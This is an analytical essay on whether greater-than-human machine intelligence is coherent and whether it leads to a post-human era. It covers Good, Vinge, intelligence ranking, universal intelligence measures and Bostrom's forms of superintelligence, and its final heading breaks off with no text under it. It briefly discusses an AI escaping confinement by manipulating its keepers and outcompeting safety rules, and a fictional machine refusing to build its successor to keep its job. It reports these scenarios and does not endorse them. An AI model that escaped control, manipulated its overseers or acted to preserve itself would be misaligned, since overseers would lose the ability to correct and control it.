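# Greater-than-human machine intelligence and the post-human era: what the terms mean and whether one follows from the other

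## The argument from smarter machines to a post-human era

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, argued that greater-than-human intelligence would set off such an explosion and end the human era. He called the turning point "the Singularity". Greater-than-human intelligence here means intelligence above that of the most intelligent unaided human. Superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level, and human-level AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether these terms have a clear meaning, whether such machines could exist, and what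 would happen to people if they did.

### Good's inference

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

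Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, so anyone who grants that such a machine exists has already granted that it designs machines better than any human engineer. The definition doesn't specify how much better its designs would be or how long they would take. "Even better" could mean slightly better, after years of effort. Good came closest to filling this gap in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the cost would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no argument for this figure, which matters because it makes going from ordinary human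 ability to far beyond it a short step in engineering terms.

Good had been working towards the idea for some years before 1965. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, described a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion" that would end in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps in more detail. In that account, the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton only a small percentage on top of that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it for a larger and more economical design. The 1962 essay predicted an explosion in science, meaning progress far faster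 than science had ever seen, whereas by 1965 Good was describing an explosion in intelligence itself. The difference matters because science could speed up enormously while the machines doing it stayed about as intelligent as they were.

Good's dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

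Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage but stops just before this condition. Good was ambivalent about the outcome. He begins his paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. A few pages later he values it at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but remarks that the value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

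### Vinge's essay

Vinge presented his version of the argument, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, only the first of which is AI in the usual sense. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might together "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

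The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended as of 2026. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that this sort of thing would happen within thirty years.

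Vinge's argument for the end of the human era begins with the claim that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. He saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared this change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, in which the world itself is the testing ground. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at far higher speeds would create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

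Vinge's analogy is reasonable but limited. It supplies a mechanism and one case in which a jump in that mechanism changed which species dominated the planet. The jump in that case was in the speed of trying out ideas, which may or may not carry over to every kind of problem. Vinge did not overstate the analogy. He wrote of what happens a month or two after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

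Vinge again drew on animals to argue against Good, saying that people could no more make a tool of the kind of machine Good described than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can make a tool of a person. If so, the machine would almost certainly not meet Good's condition that it be docile.

Much of the rest of the essay is about whether anyone could stop or steer the process, which Vinge doubted. He argued that each advance in automation is so useful in business, war and even art that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Physical confinement would fail because a mind a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competition would favor machines without them. The outcomes he listed include human extinction and, perhaps worse in his view, a world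 in which roughly human minds survive as narrow, obsessively dedicated components of larger ones. In the most favorable outcome, humans become their own successors, but he thought that even then, minds that copy, merge and resize themselves would be too strange for ordinary ideas of good and evil.

He also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the power of a human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress might flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up. People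 would have very powerful machines and probably a golden age, but no further progress.

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. The term's use for human history goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians, Ulam and his friend John von Neumann. In an obituary of von Neumann, Ulam (1958) recalled talking with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark takes up one sentence and does not mention thinking machines. In those years, von Neumann was worried about ordinary technology on a planet of fixed size. He argued in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* that the industrial revolution had used up the safety margin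 that ever more territory had once provided.

Vinge attributed the Singularity to a different cause. He wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He may not have got the word from Ulam, since his comment that von Neumann "even uses the term" reads more as if he had found a precedent. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, Vinge dates his first use of the word in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. Two years after the 1993 essay, he gave *Wired* another reason for the name, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point"; Elon University preserves the quotation in a collection of predictions.

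By then "singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the word's users into three schools: accelerating change (technological progress speeds up further progress), the event horizon (the future becomes unpredictable) and the intelligence explosion. Chalmers associates the first with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the second with Vinge and the third with Good, and uses the word only for the third. The ideas don't require one another. Technology could accelerate for centuries without any machine designing its successor, and an intelligence explosion might be fairly predictable. A claim that the singularity is near, or that it is nonsense, is therefore unclear unless the speaker explains which idea they mean.

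### Four claims

Taken together, Good's inference and Vinge's conclusion need the following:

1. One mind can be more intelligent than another, in a sense that covers machines as well as people.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Such machines would produce much better ones, and continue until they reached superintelligence.
4. A post-human era would follow.

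A person can accept any of these claims and still reject the next one. The first is an assumption that Chalmers states explicitly and Good never discusses. Someone might hold that no single property is "intelligence", or that nobody can measure and compare the relevant properties across very different systems. That person would consider the second and third claims indefinite rather than false.

Someone could accept that minds can be ranked and still expect machines to stay below the top human rank. Good took this possibility seriously in 1962, imagining machines that translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He wrote that if machines had such a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist.

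The third claim can fail even if machines surpass us. Suppose the first machine to do so beats the best human designer by ten points on some agreed scale, and each successor adds half the previous gain. Every machine is then better than its maker, but none is ever more than twenty points ahead of the best human designer. Good's two sentences are consistent with this. A machine might also decline to build its replacement. Good knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refused for fear of losing its job, and he answered that the machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

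Good and Vinge disagree about the fourth claim. Both accepted the intelligence explosion, but Good hoped that people would stay in charge, and in 1962 he wanted a single great machine under the control of the United Nations. Vinge thought that people would lose control. Part of their disagreement depends on what "post-human" means, since the term could describe a world without humans, a world that humans no longer direct, or a world of greatly altered humans.

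If someone gives each claim a four-in-five chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is about 41 percent. That is substantial for such a large conclusion, but far from "unquestionably". The figure also covers only this route. Large numbers of machines somewhat better than people might displace them without an intelligence explosion, and von Neumann's remark described human affairs breaking off without any superhuman machine. Refuting the third claim would therefore weaken the support for the fourth but not disprove it.

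Vinge and Chalmers use the word "amplification" for different things. Vinge's intelligence amplification (IA) means raising human intelligence with computers, networks and interfaces. His example was a person with a PhD and a good workstation, who even in 1993 could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he thought IA a much easier road to superhumanity than AI. Chalmers's amplification premise is the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, which doesn't require anyone to have an enhanced brain. Vinge's IA therefore belongs with the second claim, as another way of getting past the human level, while Chalmers's premise is a version of the third. Evidence that people work better with computers supports IA but has almost no bearing on whether a machine above the human level would soon build one far above it.

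### Incoherent, impossible, unlikely

Objections to the argument also make three different claims, and critics often argue for one but conclude another. A critic who calls greater-than-human intelligence incoherent is saying that the phrase has no definite meaning, like "north of the North Pole". A critic who calls it impossible accepts that the phrase has a meaning but says that logic, physics or the theory of computation rules such intelligence out. A critic who calls it unlikely accepts that it is possible but disputes the odds or the date.

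Platt's joke about the permanent thirty years and Good's failed dates are fair evidence that enthusiasts are bad at timing, but they have no bearing on whether greater-than-human machine intelligence is possible. People also draw too much from doubts about measurement when they go from "no single number ranks all minds" to "no machine will ever out-design us". Machines could take over the design of machines whether or not such a number exists.

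Arguments about consciousness also tend to get more weight than they deserve. The philosopher John Searle argued that a perfect emulation of a brain might still lack a mind. Even if he is right, the emulation might perform just as well, which is why Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior alone. Vinge listed Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose as arguing against the "practicality" of machine sapience, but both were arguing about what is possible in principle.

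Muehlhauser (2012), answering a critic, points out that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Even a sound proof that intelligence cannot grow without limit would therefore not rule out such an explosion.

Vinge's worst case for hardware is a gap of ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years. This would make his forecast wrong, but it would only delay the event until the middle of the twenty-first century. To conclude that it would never happen, he had to add that the doubling would stop.

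Defenders make the same kind of jump in the other direction. Vinge wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He moves from "can" to "will" by claiming that competition makes every ban futile, which needs evidence about governments and companies. Chalmers is more careful. He concludes only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and his examples of defeaters include a nuclear war and a decision to stop the research.

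## Whether one mind can be ranked above another

Good and Vinge both start from a comparison between minds. If "more intelligent than any human" has no definite meaning, nobody can find out whether such a machine exists, and there is no point in asking what it would build next. Critics usually argue that intelligence is a collection of abilities, that different kinds of mind have them in very different proportions, and that there is no common unit for adding them up.

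### The objection from many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in 2017 in The Technium on his own website, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that minds can't be ranked on a single scale and calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He rejects a chart in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that puts small animals at one end of a line and geniuses at the other, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness. As a test, Kelly proposes ranking eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has the evidence to do it, even though zoologists have found many differences in how these animals think. By Kelly's account, a squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet other parts of its mind are weak by human standards.

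Kelly thinks machines already surpass people in particular abilities. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and Google's search engine has a far larger memory than anyone, but nobody calls it a superhuman AI. He compares future AI to the airplane, which engineers based on birds but built with a propeller and a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature. He expects machine minds to be similarly alien, and thinks people will call them smarter only because they solve problems that people couldn't.

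The list of animals is good evidence that some pairs of minds have no clear order. But it's a list of hard cases, and few people would hesitate to rank a gorilla's mind above a clam's. To conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, Kelly needs a reason to think that advanced machines will always be hard to rank against people.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale. They note that an intelligence explosion seems to need such a scale, since a graph of intelligence over time needs a measure of intelligence on its vertical axis. To build the scale, they argue, someone would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, weight each type, score a system on each and combine the scores, perhaps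 with a penalty for severe incompetence at anything important. One model built this way might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different number.

They claim that no fact about the world makes one set of weights correct. This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about missing data, because more measurement wouldn't help. Two people could agree on every score a machine gets and still disagree about whether it is smarter than a person.

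### What counts as human-level

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to "human-level" as a standard, which they call shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

The standard seems to shift because people drop a test once a machine passes it. Chess mastery counted as a pinnacle of intellect until computers achieved it. Something similar may have happened with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, has remarked that if someone had shown him today's models seven years ago, he would probably have called them AGI (artificial general intelligence, which most people use to mean roughly human-level AI). The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026) reports that Vinyals now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. It's possible that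 the standard stayed the same, and that people believed chess or fluent conversation required broad ability, found out that it didn't, and looked for a better test of that ability.

Vagueness is a harder problem to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. An interviewer told him that Sam Altman of OpenAI wished everybody could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" it. Both men knew roughly what AI systems could do at the time. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, reproduces Hassabis's reply. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including Einstein's ability to come up with general relativity and Mozart's or Picasso's ability to create a new genre. He also included the bodily control of elite athletes.

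No human being meets this definition. It combines the abilities of the best person in each field, so a machine could outperform every living individual at most things and still fall short. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a separate test of original thought, which Hassabis proposed in February. A system is given only what science knew before 1901 and must arrive unaided at the results Einstein published in 1905. Only one of the physicists working in those years produced all of those results, so this is a reasonable test of genius, but "human-level" is a misleading name for passing it.

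Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the standard unprincipled because it defines generality by one species' habits. Apes are presumably general intelligences too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, forget what they have learned, and can hold very little in mind at once. They also succeed only in a narrow range of surroundings. Almost all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, much as a language model would fail on a server in a desert with no power.

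These complaints count against the label more than the comparison. "Tall" is vague, its threshold varies by country, and a basketball team would set it to suit itself, yet some people are plainly taller than others. Height has only one dimension, though, so the argument that "more intelligent" fails as well must rest on the objection about weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it resembles a typical human one. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain, and makes mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image recognition, where researchers can get a program to mislabel a picture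 by altering it in ways no person notices. Critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to image features that people cannot see. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

If this is right, a single result, such as a ridiculous error or a high IQ score, is weak evidence of whether a system is far below people or level with them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like the philosopher Susan Schneider, also expect AI to become very capable without its overall range of abilities ever looking human. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as the signal that superintelligence is close might be caught off guard. This view is a poor reason to dismiss Vinge, because it implies only that such landmarks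 are unreliable, and machines could still soon do a great deal that people can't.

### Three tasks

To see how much the objection about weights rules out, suppose a person and two machines take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Machine M | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 61 |
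| Machine N | 95 | 90 | 71 | 85.3 | 79.6 |

With equal weights, M beats the human by 75 to 70. With 60 percent of the weight on the third test, M loses by 61 to 70. If the first two tests split the remaining weight equally, the human leads once the third test's weight exceeds three-sevenths, or about 43 percent. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them penalizes a low score more, and M then loses by 342,000 to 343,000. M's scores are the same in every calculation, so whether M is smarter than the human on these three tests has no answer until somebody picks a formula, which is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point.

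N, however, ranks above the human whatever positive weights are used. If the three weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, its lead is 25*a* + 20*b* + *c*. N dominates the human, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Any formula that gives credit for doing better on each test will put N ahead, including formulas that multiply the marks or penalize incompetence. The marks don't need to be in comparable units, because dominance only requires telling better from worse on each test separately.

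"Smarter than humans" can therefore have a clear meaning, because a mind that dominates another ranks above it under any choice of weights. Good seems to have had something like this in mind. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine describes dominance by a wide margin over a very long list of intellectual activities. It also avoids having to say who the cleverest human is, which would again depend on the weights. The definition is demanding, however, because a machine would have to beat the best specialist on every test. N dominates a person who scores 70 on everything, but not a specialist who scores 98 on the first test.

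Dominance also depends on which tests are on the list and how finely they are divided. If we add a fourth test on which the human scores 70 and N scores zero, N no longer dominates, and with equal weights its average falls to 64, below the human's 70. Splitting a test can also end N's dominance. N's 71 on the third test might be the average of 90 on one half and 52 on the other, and if the halves were counted separately, N would be behind on one of them. For many pairs, including M and the human, dominance gives no ranking in either direction.

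Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is looser: it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine could meet this definition and still be bad at tickling children. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give each domain, because the definition doesn't specify which domains are of interest or how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

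Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, but that no single system will do everything better than people do. This prediction makes sense only if the comparison is meaningful, so it belongs among the arguments that superhuman AI is unlikely. He supports it with an engineering maxim that nobody can optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. That is plausible for two machines built with the same resources, but it is little evidence about how a machine would compare with a person, because their resources are very different. A phone takes worse photographs than a current professional camera, but it outperforms both the first digital cameras and the first pocket calculators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of machines.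 This is a safer prediction, because a single exception on a long enough list of abilities would make it true. But that exception would matter little if people were still better at massage while machines outdid them at science, engineering and strategy.

Good's inference uses only one item on the list, the ability to design machines. One version of Chalmers's argument relies on a chosen ability of this kind and needs no measure of overall intelligence.

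### Why people seem easier to rank

People say that one person is brighter than another without listing the abilities they mean, and they often agree. Psychologists explain this by the tendency of mental abilities to go together. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. Later researchers found positive correlations across a very wide range of mental tests. In a typical collection of tests, a single factor accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variation between people.

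When abilities are correlated, the weight given to each one matters less, because someone who scores well on nearly everything will rank near the top under almost any weighting. Even among humans the correlations are far from perfect, and two people with different strengths can swap places when the weights change. But the rankings are stable enough for employers and schools to find them useful.

Researchers still disagree about what *g* is. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken a statistical summary for a thing in the head. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 that the same correlations would appear without any general ability if each test drew on a random selection of many small, unrelated abilities. Howard Gardner, in *Frames of Mind* (1983), divided the mind into several separate intelligences. Psychometricians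 reply to Gardner that scores on tests of supposedly separate abilities do correlate, and that a summary that predicts school and job performance is useful whatever causes it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with Gardner and write of "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills, but that phrase overstates how weakly ordinary test scores correlate.

Their case against giving machines IQ scores is still sound. The factor *g* is a pattern in how humans differ from one another. People who are good at visual puzzles tend to have other useful abilities, so a short test can stand in for a long list. Language models can already score above the human average on such tests, but hardly anyone infers that they could run a household or a laboratory. Someone would have to check that the same abilities go together in machines before interpreting a machine's score like a person's.

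### A measure not built around people

Daniel Dennett raised a broader worry in a symposium on Chalmers's 2010 article. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it measures. Bruiger (2018) makes the related argument, in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, that people first formed the idea of intelligence from experience with living creatures, and that AI researchers then narrowed it to the problem-solving modern societies prize while pretending the narrower idea was universal.

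Chalmers gives two replies. The first is that an anthropocentric measure still captures something humans care about, so a machine far beyond people on that measure would be enormously significant. The second is that the argument may still hold on a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise. The first reply is stronger. If machines surpass people at science and engineering, it hardly matters that another species would have chosen different abilities to measure. But people also care about different things, so this reply narrows the choice of weights without settling it. The second reply depends on there being a suitable measure with no human bias.

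Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a candidate in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their idea is to test an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and to let simplicity set the weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule by which it picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed "reference machine", roughly a choice of programming language. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

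Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns full reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the 10-bit one gains 128 times as much as an agent with the opposite results. Real programs are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula has no term for species, and it gives every agent a single number, so any two agents have a definite order. In theory, this is the kind of scale that Kelly and Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe does not exist.

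One practical difficulty is that no program can calculate K in general, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. The measure is still meaningful, because a quantity can be well defined even if it can't be computed.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so complexity differs between two reference machines by at most a constant. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here it appears in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The constant matters most for environments with very short programs, which also have most of the total weight.

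In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that for any computable policy, however stupid, one can construct a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Even always pressing the same button would do. The constructed machine gives a very short program to an environment that permanently stops giving reward as soon as the agent departs from the policy. By the same method, an agent that is optimal on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

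These machines are arguably contrived, and natural ones may well give similar rankings of agents that differ a lot. But there is no agreed definition of a natural reference machine, so choosing one requires human judgment, which the formula was supposed to do without.

They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof uses "buddy environments". To dominate the button-presser, a brilliant agent must at some point act differently from it. There is a computable environment that gives high rewards from then on if the agent presses the button at that point, and none if it does anything else. The button-presser does better in that environment, so the brilliant agent doesn't dominate it.

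This is the most general form of the fourth test. If the list includes every computable environment, then for any given machine it includes one that the machine fails, so no mind ranks above any other by dominance. The theorem supports Kelly's conclusion, but only for a list that nobody has reason to use. Few of the tasks people do for a living reward one arbitrary action and punish every alternative forever.

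### Skill and learning

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on its results, regardless of how much help it had beforehand. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to such measures in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by building knowledge of it into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. High skill at chess then reflects the developer's intelligence more than the program's.

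Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skill. For each task in a stated range, he takes the difficulty of generalizing from the training examples to the situations the system will face, and divides it by the sum of the system's built-in knowledge and its experience. He then averages over the tasks, weighting each by how much the evaluator values it. Suppose a person and a program reach the same standard at a new game, with equally little prior knowledge, but the person needs 100 rounds and the program needs 100,000. The person would score far higher on Chollet's measure, even though the two are equally skilled at the game.

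So the ranking of two minds can depend on whether we compare their performance or their ability to learn. Chollet's argument for preferring learning is persuasive if we want to know how a mind would cope with something new, but it's less clear that learning is what matters for an intelligence explosion. A machine that became an outstanding designer of AI systems through very inefficient training would still be an outstanding designer. It would fall short only if its successors required ideas that its training hadn't prepared it for, which may well be the case.

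Chollet's measure still depends on which tasks are included, as he acknowledges. He recommends comparing machines with humans, whose intelligence he considers general only in a limited sense.

### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

The word "general" became the subject of a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, appeared on a podcast episode dated December 15, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence". LeCun argued that people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general. He gave the example of chess, at which humans "suck" because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

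Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that brains and the large models behind current AI are approximate Turing machines, the idealized computers of mathematical theory, and so could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

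In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that humans are neither general nor universal. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they regard as far from obvious, people have finite memory and time and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only in comparison with other humans.

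LeCun's side has the better argument about Turing machines. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory and a program that tries every hypothesis in turn, would also learn anything computable eventually. That computer is as general as Einstein in this sense, so we cannot rank minds by this kind of generality. Kelly had made much the same point in 2017, writing that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time and storage.

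Hassabis's remark about the 747 is harder to dismiss, because people do well at many things that evolution could not have prepared them for. The "tiny sliver" reply compares human abilities with the set of all possible problems, but nearly all of those are arbitrary puzzles with no pattern or use. Goldfeder and colleagues also exclude those problems from the goal they propose for the field.

That goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly the system acquires new skills. The paper presents this as better than existing definitions of AGI, which it criticizes as impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to assess. It considers Legg and Hutter's definition impossible to achieve because no system with finite resources could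 perform strongly across all computable environments. This is a fair objection to making a perfect score the target, but a weaker one to ranking agents, since two agents can both fall far short of perfection and still score differently.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning or search method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Legg and Hutter's measure weights problems unequally, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a list of tasks that people care about.

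The new definition still has the problem of how to weight different tasks. Suppose that learner A needs 1 hour to master chess and 100 to master cooking, while learner B needs 10 hours for each. B is much faster by total hours, 20 to 101, but if the hours are multiplied instead, they tie at 100. Somebody also has to decide which tasks count as useful. The paper leaves this open, suggesting economic value or social agreement as possible answers, and treats the choice as largely separate from its argument. But the choice is a large part of the problem of ranking two systems.

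LeCun believes machines could surpass people, although his slogan about general intelligence can sound like a denial of this and like support for Kelly. In an earlier talk that Columbia Engineering reported, he called humans highly specialized and said that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Exceeding humans at every task they can do, given time to learn, is dominance. LeCun and his co-authors doubt that a single undivided system is the way to achieve it. They expect a specialist to beat a generalist at any given job unless the generalist contains specialized parts and sends each task to the right one, as some large models already do.

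Good's inference might need only a specialist. A system that could only design better AI systems would be narrow, and on most lists of abilities it could not be ranked above or below a human. But it would still outperform people at designing AI systems, the one activity on which the inference depends.

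## Faster, more numerous, or better in kind

A machine could outperform people at designing AI systems by producing the same designs sooner, producing many at once, or finding designs that no human engineer would have reached. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, compares this to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Few people doubt that machines can be fast and numerous, but people disagree about whether any mind could be better in kind than a human one.

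### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind does, but much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer simulation of a brain, detailed enough to think as the brain does. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is about right, since a four-hour afternoon would give the emulation 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years without a break. At a million times brain speed, it would do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind, and Bostrom suggests that it might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual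 world.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's condition that its overall performance in many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. A collective can improve by gaining members or organizing them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person thinking ten times as fast would need a tenth of the time. A single fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group on most tasks, because it doesn't have to brief colleagues or wait for them.

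Nobody knows how much simply having more machines would add. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* claimed, from a count of significant advances in science and technology, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organization, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another reader, who worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments needed a flake and a few wires, but within years a publishable experiment required stacking several spotless layers in exact positions. The count is informal, and either explanation would fit it. Under either one, a million human-level machines would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries as one machine.

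The remaining form is quality superintelligence, which Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it were no quicker at ordinary tasks. Human vision is a useful comparison. People recognize a friend at a glance because much of the brain is specialized for seeing, and they would be far slower if they had to reason about patches of light. Bostrom suggests that machines could have equally powerful specialized systems for subjects in which people have only slow, general reasoning. Such a machine might notice the flaw in a large computer program as easily as people recognize a friend.

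### The dog's mind

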